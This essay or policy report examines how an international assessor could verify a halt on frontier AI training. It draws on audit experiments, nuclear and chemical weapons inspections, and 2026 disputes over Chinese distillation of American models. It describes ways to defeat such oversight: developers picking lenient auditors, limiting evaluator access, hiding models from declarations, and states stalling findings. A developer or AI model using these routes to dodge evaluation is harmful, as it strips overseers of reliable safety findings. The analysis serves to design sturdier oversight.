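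China didn't need its own nominee on the team. According to WilmerHale, senior people at the host organisation wanted something from China and passed the pressure down to staff whose careers depended on them. The changes were small and technical enough to look like ordinary corrections. Someone could alter an AI assessment in the same way, by reclassifying a few cheating attempts or excluding a few tasks. A UN-hosted assessor would depend on an organisation that is short of money and waiting for member states, including the United States, to pay their dues.

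To guard against this, the assessor could have its own budget and a head whom the host's leaders can't dismiss. Its staff could log every change made to the data after the first calculation, with the name of whoever asked for it. A second team could recalculate the result from the original records, which would have exposed the seven-place discrepancy in China's ranking.

### The Gujarat experiment

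The best evidence on how to protect auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories in polluting industries had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) covers 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which the researchers randomly put 233 under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

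1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

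Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully about the factories assigned to them than about those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI, which has too few qualified evaluators to replace many of them.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they would be harder to reproduce for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again with standard equipment and compare them with a legal limit. A gap between two teams' results for the same AI model wouldn't show that either team was lenient, because results can vary even when both teams are honest. The assessor would need saved records of each test and a standard procedure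 that a second team could rerun.

The Gujarat regulator also had no reason to favour one factory over another, but in a treaty, the governments paying into the central fund would have a stake in the findings. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions for the UN panel, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. States could also fix their contributions by formula several years in advance, making it harder to cut the budget after an unwelcome finding.

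### Rotation

Auditors who keep returning to the same company can grow too friendly with it, as the factory inspections suggested. Regular rotation limits this, and a successor will soon read the departing auditor's files. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied accounting firms in China, where the law requires the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically. They found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first.

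Replacing the whole firm costs more. Italy has required listed companies to change their accounting firm periodically since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms worked about 17 percent more hours than usual in their first year, and that measures of audit quality were lower for the first three years. Outgoing firms also charged about 7 percent more in their final year. Even when companies all follow the same standards, an accountant needs time to learn how a new client works.

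An AI evaluator may need a longer term, because each developer has its own training software, monitoring tools and unpublished models. If learning a company's systems takes three months, that is a quarter of a one-year term but a twelfth of a three-year term. A newcomer is also most likely to miss a model that the company has left off its declaration.

Replacing only part of a team each year would keep some of that knowledge. If six evaluators served staggered three-year terms, two would leave each year and four would stay. Rotating individuals while keeping the organisation also costs less than replacing both. But rotating individuals doesn't help if the organisation depends on the company for money or access.

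### Conflict rules, national quotas and selection by lot

Disclosure is the mildest rule about conflicts of interest, and it can make advice more biased. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess how much money was in a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20 if they kept this interest secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the difference. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The experiment used small sums and strangers, so professional panels may behave differently, but it is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

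Excluding people with conflicts of interest works better, but the panel loses some of the people who know most. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review voted for it 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. By analogy, a halt panel could keep an expert who has advised many developers and exclude one who has worked for a single developer. However, developers from the same country might all oppose a halt, in which case ties to several of them would not cancel out as they do for drug companies.

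Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations of interest in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

National quotas can stop any one state from controlling a panel. The UN panel may have no more than two members of any nationality, so the United States and China each have at most 5 percent of the places, and a majority of 21 would need members from at least 11 countries. But members may still favour their own countries. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their home country about 90 percent of the time when it was a party. A halt panel could bar members from deciding on models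 from their own country. But if both American members had to step aside from a case about an American model while both Chinese members stayed, the US government would call the panel biased. Excluding both countries' nationals from such cases would be fairer, but it would remove experts from the two countries that train most frontier models.

Quotas can also exclude scarce expertise. The Future of Life Institute argued that the EU's scientific panel should keep a majority of places for Europeans but open nearly half to experts from anywhere, because few people have advanced knowledge of AI risks.

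Choosing panel members by lot takes the final choice of members away from governments, but the result depends on who is in the pool. Suppose nine members are drawn from a pool of 60 qualified experts, and State A can count on some of those 60 to vote its way regardless of the evidence. The chance that the draw gives State A a majority of five or more is as follows:

| State A's supporters in the pool | Chance of a majority on the panel |
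|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 1% |
| 24 of 60 | 25% |
| 30 of 60 | 50% |

If State A could name five members directly, it would need only five supporters in the pool to get its majority. Under a lottery, it would need to fill much of the pool with supporters, which is slower and easier to notice. A lottery can still produce a panel with no one who understands biological weapons, so the organisers would have to draw separately from specialists in each field. Drawing a new panel shortly before each case begins would also leave less time to pressure members or offer them jobs.

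### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers of this voluntary accord. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

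The accord doesn't define an independent auditor. It sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or testing methods, and doesn't require their findings to be published. It also gives the government no role in choosing or approving them. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

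The company under audit picks the auditor, as it did under Gujarat's old system, and that was the feature that mattered most there. ITPro reports that OpenAI says its agreements with four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluator's team in many of these arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists some conventional safeguards among its protocols, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These address personal ties to OpenAI more than the evaluator's need to be invited back.

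Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators err in a company's favour, so the figures from Gujarat can't be applied to them. Evaluators such as METR also have a public reputation to protect and have published criticism of companies that let them in, while most pollution auditors worked out of public view. But a company that can shop around for auditors benefits in the same way as one that chooses which version of its model to submit. Suppose each of four auditors has an independent 20 percent chance of missing a real crossing. A company that could tell in advance which auditors would miss it would find at least one 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if its auditor were assigned at random.

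The signatories could adopt the Gujarat rules without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, agree on a list of qualified evaluators, and have an outside body assign one to each company at random for two or three years. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests. The companies would object that some evaluators can't protect their secrets, but they could settle this by vetting the whole list before the draw. Vetting evaluators after they are assigned would let the companies choose their own again. The list would be short at first. A federal agency running the draw would answer to an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead, so a body that neither the companies nor the White House controls would be more credible.

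Random assignment and central payment also do little to help an evaluator who sees only what the company selects. In Gujarat, the auditor could measure emissions directly by putting a probe in the chimney. The accord does not cover access, so a company could give a randomly chosen auditor it dislikes less access than one it favours, unless the terms were the same for every auditor and fixed before the draw.

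## How can a state delay or block a finding?

Even an honest and well-funded assessor may be unable to report in time. A state that can't influence the assessor's judgement can deny it access to evidence, dispute its findings, or stop its oversight board from acting. Most of the evidence below comes from nuclear and chemical weapons inspections.

### What a delay is worth

With the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of 2^(d/4) during a delay of d months. In eight months it doubles twice, a fourfold increase.

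In the earlier hypothetical, State A's model reaches the 32-hour threshold in month four. If State A delays the finding until month twelve, it will have a model that can manage 128-hour tasks. State B, six months behind, will have crossed the threshold in month ten and reached 45 hours by month twelve. From month ten on, both governments have a model to protect, and perhaps neither wants the assessor to report.

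The size of the gain depends on the doubling time. Over eight months, task length would grow by a factor of about 6.7 at METR's faster estimate of 89 days, and by a factor of about 2.4 at its slower estimate of 196 days.

### Refusing access

Iran has not let inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency doesn't know how much survives and can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear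 watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says that the war makes safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran has not suspended its obligations. Another Iranian official complained that the attackers disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext to condemn Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The four Western powers answer that inspectors are ready to go and that no technical obstacle prevents them. Danger to inspectors doesn't explain why Iran has withheld information about its uranium, although disclosing the uranium's location to the agency might help Israel target it.

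A state could close a data centre to assessors after a cyberattack or during a military emergency. If the rules require direct evidence for a finding, the state can block one by refusing access. An agreement could instead treat the refusal itself as a breach. The IAEA's board did something similar in June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, without having to show that Iran was building a bomb.

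### Demanding more evidence

In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The inquiry blamed some attacks on the Syrian government and others on Islamic State. It was due to report by 26 October 2017 on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun that April.

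On 24 October the United States proposed renewing the inquiry for a year. Russia, Syria's ally, wanted to discuss the coming report first, according to Gulf Times, and vetoed the renewal. The vote was 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The report appeared two days later and held the Syrian government responsible.

The Council voted again on 16 November. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site of the attack and that the chain of custody for their evidence was incomplete. It proposed renewing the inquiry on terms that would have sent teams to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase. The head of the inquiry, Edmond Mulet, maintained that his evidence was sufficient and reliable. China's representative shared Russia's concern and noted that the inquiry had cited security and the passage of time as its reasons for not visiting the site.

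Russia and its allies weren't the only states with doubts. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017) records that Egypt wanted field visits and that Ethiopia questioned some of the conclusions, although Ethiopia voted for the American draft. Russia vetoed that draft, which again received 11 votes to 2. The Russian version, which Bolivia put forward, lost by 4 votes to 7. The next day Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that Japan had proposed to allow more discussion, and the mandate expired at midnight.

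Some of the criticism was reasonable, but by letting the inquiry expire, Russia ended the body that could have made the visits Russia was asking for. Egypt's idea of deciding on renewal separately from the contents of any report was better. A state under a halt agreement could always request one more test, because no set of tests settles what a model can do. The state would be easier to believe if it said in advance what result it would accept and let the assessor run the test.

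### Disputing the mandate

With the Council blocked, Britain turned to the OPCW, where no member state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Another 26 states abstained, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and all five amendments proposed by opponents failed.

Russia argued that naming culprits "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW" (AOL, 2018). Its chief delegate, Kalamanov (2018), accused the decision's supporters of politicizing and dividing the organisation. The legal objection had some basis, because the chemical weapons treaty requires inspectors to report information that could identify a weapon's origin but doesn't plainly give them the job of assigning blame.

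The OPCW's new team published its first findings in April 2020 and held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Russia had lost the vote, but almost 29 months had passed since the old inquiry expired. In that time, AI models with a four-month doubling time would have gone through seven doublings, a factor of 128.

A government could easily find boundaries of this kind in an AI agreement. It could say that assessors authorized to test for hacking can't report on biological weapons, or that a treaty on civilian models doesn't cover a military version of such a model.

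### Keeping the item off the agenda

Opponents can also try to prevent a vote. At the October 2017 meeting on Syria, Russia moved to adjourn and lost by 4 votes to 8, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. That November, it asked the Council to vote on the American draft before its own, and lost by 3 votes to 7. In March 2024, it forced a vote on whether to adopt the agenda for a meeting on North Korea, and lost that vote too. These attempts failed because permanent members can't veto procedural decisions.

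A state can use the agenda to delay a finding more effectively where a chair or a consensus rule decides what members discuss. Even if a hostile chair could postpone a finding for only one month, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by 19 percent in that time. The chemical weapons treaty makes postponement harder by letting a third of its members call a special session. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Britain and 11 other countries requested one on 29 May 2018, with support from more than 64 countries. The session opened four weeks later.

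### Withholding votes

States can block a finding by abstaining when it needs a fixed number of votes. If a board has nine members and a finding needs six votes, four abstentions leave at most five votes in favor, so the finding fails. The four states don't have to criticize the evidence, and each can tell its allies that it never voted against them.

If the board instead required two-thirds of the votes cast, five votes to none would be enough to pass a finding. To stop it, the other four members would have to vote against it, which would put their opposition on record. Such a rule would also need a minimum number of votes in favour, or two members could carry a finding while the other seven abstained.

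The OPCW leaves out abstentions when it calculates whether a decision has the required two-thirds majority. In June 2018, the 82 votes in favor were 77 percent of the votes cast, so the decision passed. If abstentions had counted, the 26 members that abstained would have blocked it, because 82 was only 62 percent of the members that voted or abstained.

The IAEA's board decides most questions by a simple majority of votes cast, and the agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. Even so, the board took from 2003 to 2006 to report Iran. In June 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The United States wanted the board to refer the case to the Council, but France, Germany and Britain withheld their support while they negotiated with Iran, which suspended its enrichment work.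 The talks collapsed in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment.

On 24 September the board found Iran in non-compliance. Russia and China, which argued that the agency could resolve the matter without the Council, were among the 12 members that abstained. The Europeans had first proposed an immediate referral and then a November deadline, but they dropped the deadline because they feared it would be a "deal breaker", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Russia and China eventually accepted a referral in exchange for a promise that the Council would not act until after the board's March meeting, according to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The board voted for the referral on 4 February 2006.

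The second case was also slow. The agency had been investigating the uranium traces since 2018, but the board did not make its new finding of non-compliance until 12 June 2025. It put off the referral to give Iran time to cooperate, and voted for it only on 9 September 2026. Iran called both resolutions political. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Iran also complained that the board had voted on the second resolution rather than adopting it by consensus.

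| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Would it pass with two-thirds of all 35 members (24 votes)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | No |
| Referral, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |
| Referral, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | No |

Requiring six votes out of nine is the same two-thirds rule as requiring 24 out of 35, and it would have blocked three of these four decisions. In September 2026 a single vote would have changed the result, and one member couldn't vote because it hadn't paid its dues.

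Members may also hesitate because the assessor can lose its access after a finding. Two days before the 2006 referral, Iran warned that it would end its voluntary cooperation. It then did so, and the agency had to remove some of its seals and cameras. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that another critical resolution in November 2025 led Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections. An AI developer's government could make a similar threat before a vote, and the assessor might prefer limited access to none.

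### Vetoes and expiring mandates

A veto is most powerful against a body whose mandate expires. A single state with a veto can end an assessor that has a one-year mandate by refusing to renew it, whereas opponents of a permanent assessor need enough votes to pass a decision abolishing it.

Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea by vetoing the renewal of its mandate on 28 March 2024. The panel's eight experts had monitored compliance with sanctions on the country's weapons programmes since 2009, and the Security Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years. Members had postponed the 2024 vote by six days to allow more negotiation. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The mandate expired at the end of April.

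Russia's representative said the panel published biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. He also said the sanctions were out of date, burdened ordinary North Koreans and had no end date. China agreed that sanctions shouldn't last indefinitely. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun over the previous year to report on Russia's own violations (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

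The veto left the sanctions in force. Russia had demanded that they all expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, and it used the panel's renewal date as leverage. Most of the Council was willing to discuss sanctions, but Malta's representative said the discussion should be separate from the panel's mandate. In October 2024, 11 countries including the United States, South Korea and Japan set up their own monitoring team. It can collect much of the same evidence, but it has no UN authority, and Russia can more easily dismiss it as a group of opponents.

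The Syria inquiry and the North Korea panel both began with unanimous support, but this did not protect them once their work threatened a powerful member or its ally.

A state can also try to block a finding by denying investigators money. Opponents of the OPCW's new powers got a second chance in November 2018, when members had to approve the funding for them. Russia and China proposed that a group of experts review the plan first. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) describes this as an apparent attempt at obstruction. Members rejected the proposal and then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. If the budget had required unanimity, Russia could have left the investigators without salaries, even though they still had their legal powers.

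### What companies can do

Companies have no vote on an international board, but they can obstruct the work that precedes a vote. In 1975 the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that such inspectors need a warrant if the owner doesn't consent. An AI company that insisted on a warrant might delay an inspection by only a few days, but it would know that the inspectors were coming.

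Lawsuits can take years. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency hadn't shown that the old one posed a significant risk. The agency collected more evidence and issued the same limit in 1987. It was reasonable to ask for proof of a significant risk, but companies avoided the stricter limit for nine years. An AI developer could also argue that a significant risk hadn't been shown, and ask a judge to suspend the halt until the case was over.

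A company can also claim that test records contain trade secrets. Sometimes the claim will be true, because the records could reveal how the company trained a model. In the United States, trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, so the government might have to pay compensation if it passed them to foreign assessors.

Companies can gain the most by persuading their own government to object for them. From 1995 to 2001, countries negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 ban that still has none. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine inspections, although officials also doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

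Governments can also write such objections into domestic law. The American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. AI companies could ask for a similar clause, which would be easy to invoke because their models have military value.

### Procedures that withstood obstruction

A consensus rule can let a small minority of states prevent agreement, as happened at the OPCW in 2018. In June, its members voted by a two-thirds majority to give it the power to assign blame. At a review conference in late November, they needed consensus for a final document and failed to reach it because of disputes over Syria. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Syria opposed any reference to the inquiry's findings. The members and the dispute were largely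 the same as in June.

The organisations with standing mandates also survived opposition. The IAEA's mandate does not need yearly renewal, so the agency has kept reporting on Iran for more than two decades despite disputes on its board. The OPCW still existed when the Syria inquiry expired, so its members could give it the inquiry's work.

Deadlines helped most when the rules set them in advance. Under the chemical weapons treaty, members who can't reach consensus wait 24 hours and then vote, and a special session has to open within 30 days of a valid request. The IAEA's statute requires a report to the Security Council but sets no deadline. So in 2005 the Europeans had to negotiate a reporting date when setting one would hurt Iran, and they failed to get it.

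These cases provide weaker evidence for secure funding as a safeguard. The OPCW's budget vote shows that a majority can protect an investigation, but none of the three disputes shows the effect of funding separately from other factors.

These procedures produced findings but didn't make states comply. The IAEA's latest referral went to a Security Council where Russia and China can veto new penalties, although UN sanctions on Iran had already returned by a separate route. By 19 November 2026 Iran still hadn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites. A majority of countries could likewise find that an American or Chinese model had crossed the threshold, but only that country's government could stop the training without using force. A majority rule might also make the United States and China less willing to join.

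### When delay is justified

Delay can also prevent a serious mistake. During the Syria debate, Russia's ambassador recalled the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. UN inspectors in Iraq had asked for more months to finish their work, and waiting would probably have exposed the error. A finding can also have consequences that board members did not vote for. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the June 2025 finding. It must have planned the attack before the vote, but a cautious board member could still fear that a finding would help justify a war.

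Many alarms will be false if few of the models tested have crossed the threshold. Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have crossed. As in the earlier example, each test misses 20 percent of the models that have crossed and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the others. The first test correctly flags 80 models and wrongly flags 90, so more than half of the alarms are false. If the assessor retests the flagged models with an independent test, 64 models that have crossed and 9 that have not are still flagged. Only 12 percent of the alarms are now false, but the second test has also wrongly cleared 16 models.

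If the second test takes a month, a model's task length can grow by 19 percent in the meantime, which seems acceptable for so many fewer mistakes. A third test would add much less, because it would remove about 8 of the 9 remaining false alarms but wrongly clear another 13 dangerous models. The calculation assumes that the tests don't share the same flaws. It supports a short, planned retest, but not the eight-month delay that would let task length quadruple.

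Whether work continues during a delay matters as much as how long the delay lasts. Iran kept its enrichment programme largely suspended from late 2004 until August 2005 while the Europeans negotiated, so the board's slowness gave it less time to advance than the full length of the delay. An AI agreement could similarly require a developer to pause training a model while assessors repeat a disputed test of it. The developer would then gain no capability by prolonging the dispute. A false alarm would still lose the developer time, so it would have good reason to insist on a short deadline for the retest.

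## How could a rival be falsely accused of crossing the threshold?

A government may want an assessor to find that a rival's models have crossed the threshold, even if it fears the same finding about its own. It can falsely tell the assessor that the rival has crossed the threshold in secret. If the agreement gives weight to such reports, the rival may have to open its data centres to inspectors, or stop training until they have finished.

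A false allegation can be invented, exaggerated or mistaken. Suppose the threshold is a 32-hour task, as before, and State B intercepts a message in which one of State A's engineers says that a new model finished "the 20-hour job". If State B forges a second message that mentions 40 hours, the allegation is invented. If it presents the real message as proof of a crossing, the allegation is exaggerated. If its analysts wrongly believe that the model itself ran for 20 hours, on a job that would take a person weeks, the allegation is mistaken. The assessor could receive the same claim in each case, and only State B would know whether it believed the accusation.

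State B might falsely accuse State A because it wants to stop State A's training, or at least take up its engineers' time. It might want its own experts on the inspection team, because anyone who examines a training run closely will learn how the developer does it. It might need a reason for a policy it already favours, such as export controls on chips. And if State B has broken the agreement itself, it can excuse the breach by saying that State A broke it first. Developers make false accusations easier when they boast, since a rival can quote their advertising as evidence.

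### How much does an allegation prove?

Suppose that, before any accusation, there is a 5 percent chance that State A has crossed the threshold, and that State B would accuse it in 90 percent of cases where it had. The strength of State B's accusation as evidence then depends on how often State B would accuse State A when it had not crossed.

State A has crossed the threshold in 50 of 1,000 such situations, and State B alleges 45 of these crossings. If State B also alleges a crossing in 30 percent of the other 950, it makes 285 false allegations.

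| How often State B alleges a crossing when there is none | True allegations | False allegations | Chance that an allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |

Suppose an accuser has a 90 percent chance of reporting a real crossing. If p is the chance of a crossing before the allegation, and f is the chance that the accuser alleges a crossing when there was none, the chance that an allegation is true is 0.9p/(0.9p + f(1 − p)). A careless accuser's allegation raises the chance of a crossing from 5 percent to 14 percent, which is far from enough to justify a halt.

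A second state's support makes an accusation more credible only if that state has its own evidence. If an equally careless State C independently reports the same crossing, the chance that the crossing happened rises from 14 to 32 percent, but it stays at 14 percent if State C is repeating what State B told it.

Prior beliefs also matter a great deal. Someone who already thought a crossing 60 percent likely would end up at 82 percent after hearing from the careless accuser. If tests miss 20 percent of crossings and falsely flag 10 percent of models that haven't crossed, as in the earlier examples, one clean result lowers that 82 percent to 50, and two more independent clean results lower it to below 5. This assumes that the assessor is testing the right model, which the accuser will probably dispute.

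Nobody could measure these rates well for a real government, because it might make only a handful of allegations in a decade. But the history of weapons inspections shows how people judged such allegations when lives were at stake.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November after four years away. They made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before they left in March 2003, two days before the American-led invasion. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that flew further than UN rules allowed, which Iraq had begun to destroy. They found no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to search the country, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical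 stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The American case combined invention, exaggeration and honest error. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, a story that came mainly from an Iraqi defector who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The IAEA exposed forged documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger within about a month of receiving them. CIA analysts believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for rockets.

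A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that political pressure had not changed the analysts' judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2008, over the objections of most of its Republicans, that senior officials had presented some uncertain intelligence as fact. An analyst's honest mistake can therefore become an exaggerated accusation when politicians leave out the doubts.

Iraq's past made the accusations easier to believe. It had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years afterwards, so many governments already thought it likely that Iraq was hiding weapons. When inspections found nothing, American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. If no inspection result can lower the accuser's confidence, the accused cannot clear itself. A state under a halt agreement could face the same problem if it had once left a model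 off its declaration.

### The laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in laboratories there. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories through a Pentagon programme that began as a way to secure Soviet weapons. By the Pentagon's count, the programme had supported 46 laboratories and health sites over two decades to help them detect diseases and store dangerous samples safely. Russia published documents about this work and presented them as evidence of a weapons programme. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme in Ukraine and had no mandate or capacity to investigate.

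The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Russia used its two political procedures. It called a formal meeting of the members, who discussed its claims in Geneva in September 2022 and could not agree on a conclusion. It then complained to the Security Council, the first time any state had used that procedure, and proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for this, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

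No evidence has emerged that the laboratories made weapons, but no neutral investigator published a finding that they hadn't, and Russia kept repeating the claim. The claim gave Russia a supposed reason for its invasion, and Russia lost almost nothing by making it. The true details mixed in with the invented charge also made it harder to dismiss, because the United States had to explain a real programme as well as deny a false one. An accuser in an AI dispute could likewise point to a real data centre and a real model, and invent only what the model can do.

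### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

Neither history is a reason to assume that current American claims about Chinese AI are false. The most serious claim is that Chinese companies built their models by copying American ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

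If an American model had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, an accuser could argue that a Chinese model trained on its answers must have crossed it too. The accusation could be false, because a model can be trained on another's answers without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic wrote that it had matched internet addresses and data attached to the requests, that other companies had seen the same actors, and that it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These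 details would be hard to explain innocently. However, Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying account records, and it used the case to argue for export controls that it already supported.

The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo but did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the copying, the Los Angeles Times reported. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet released, and had used restricted Nvidia chips. He cited information held by the US government.

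Some public evidence pointed the same way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how they got there, because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

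Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers doubted the claim, citing a lack of evidence. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* gives two of their reasons. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute noted that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 appeared. He thought this was too little time to collect the data, train the model and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argued that distillation mainly passes on a model's style. He believed that reaching Fable's level would take large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that doing this through a competitor's paid service would be too slow and expensive.

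These objections count heavily against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable. They are weaker against the claim that it used some of Fable's answers late in training, and they hardly affect Anthropic's earlier claim that Moonshot's staff collected answers from older Claude models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was clearly far from the whole explanation.

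In September three American security agencies widened the accusation to six Chinese companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and the Chinese government as likely aware of it. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) describes the advisory as more detailed than earlier American accusations. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies named time periods, skills and American models, but did not show the records behind these claims.

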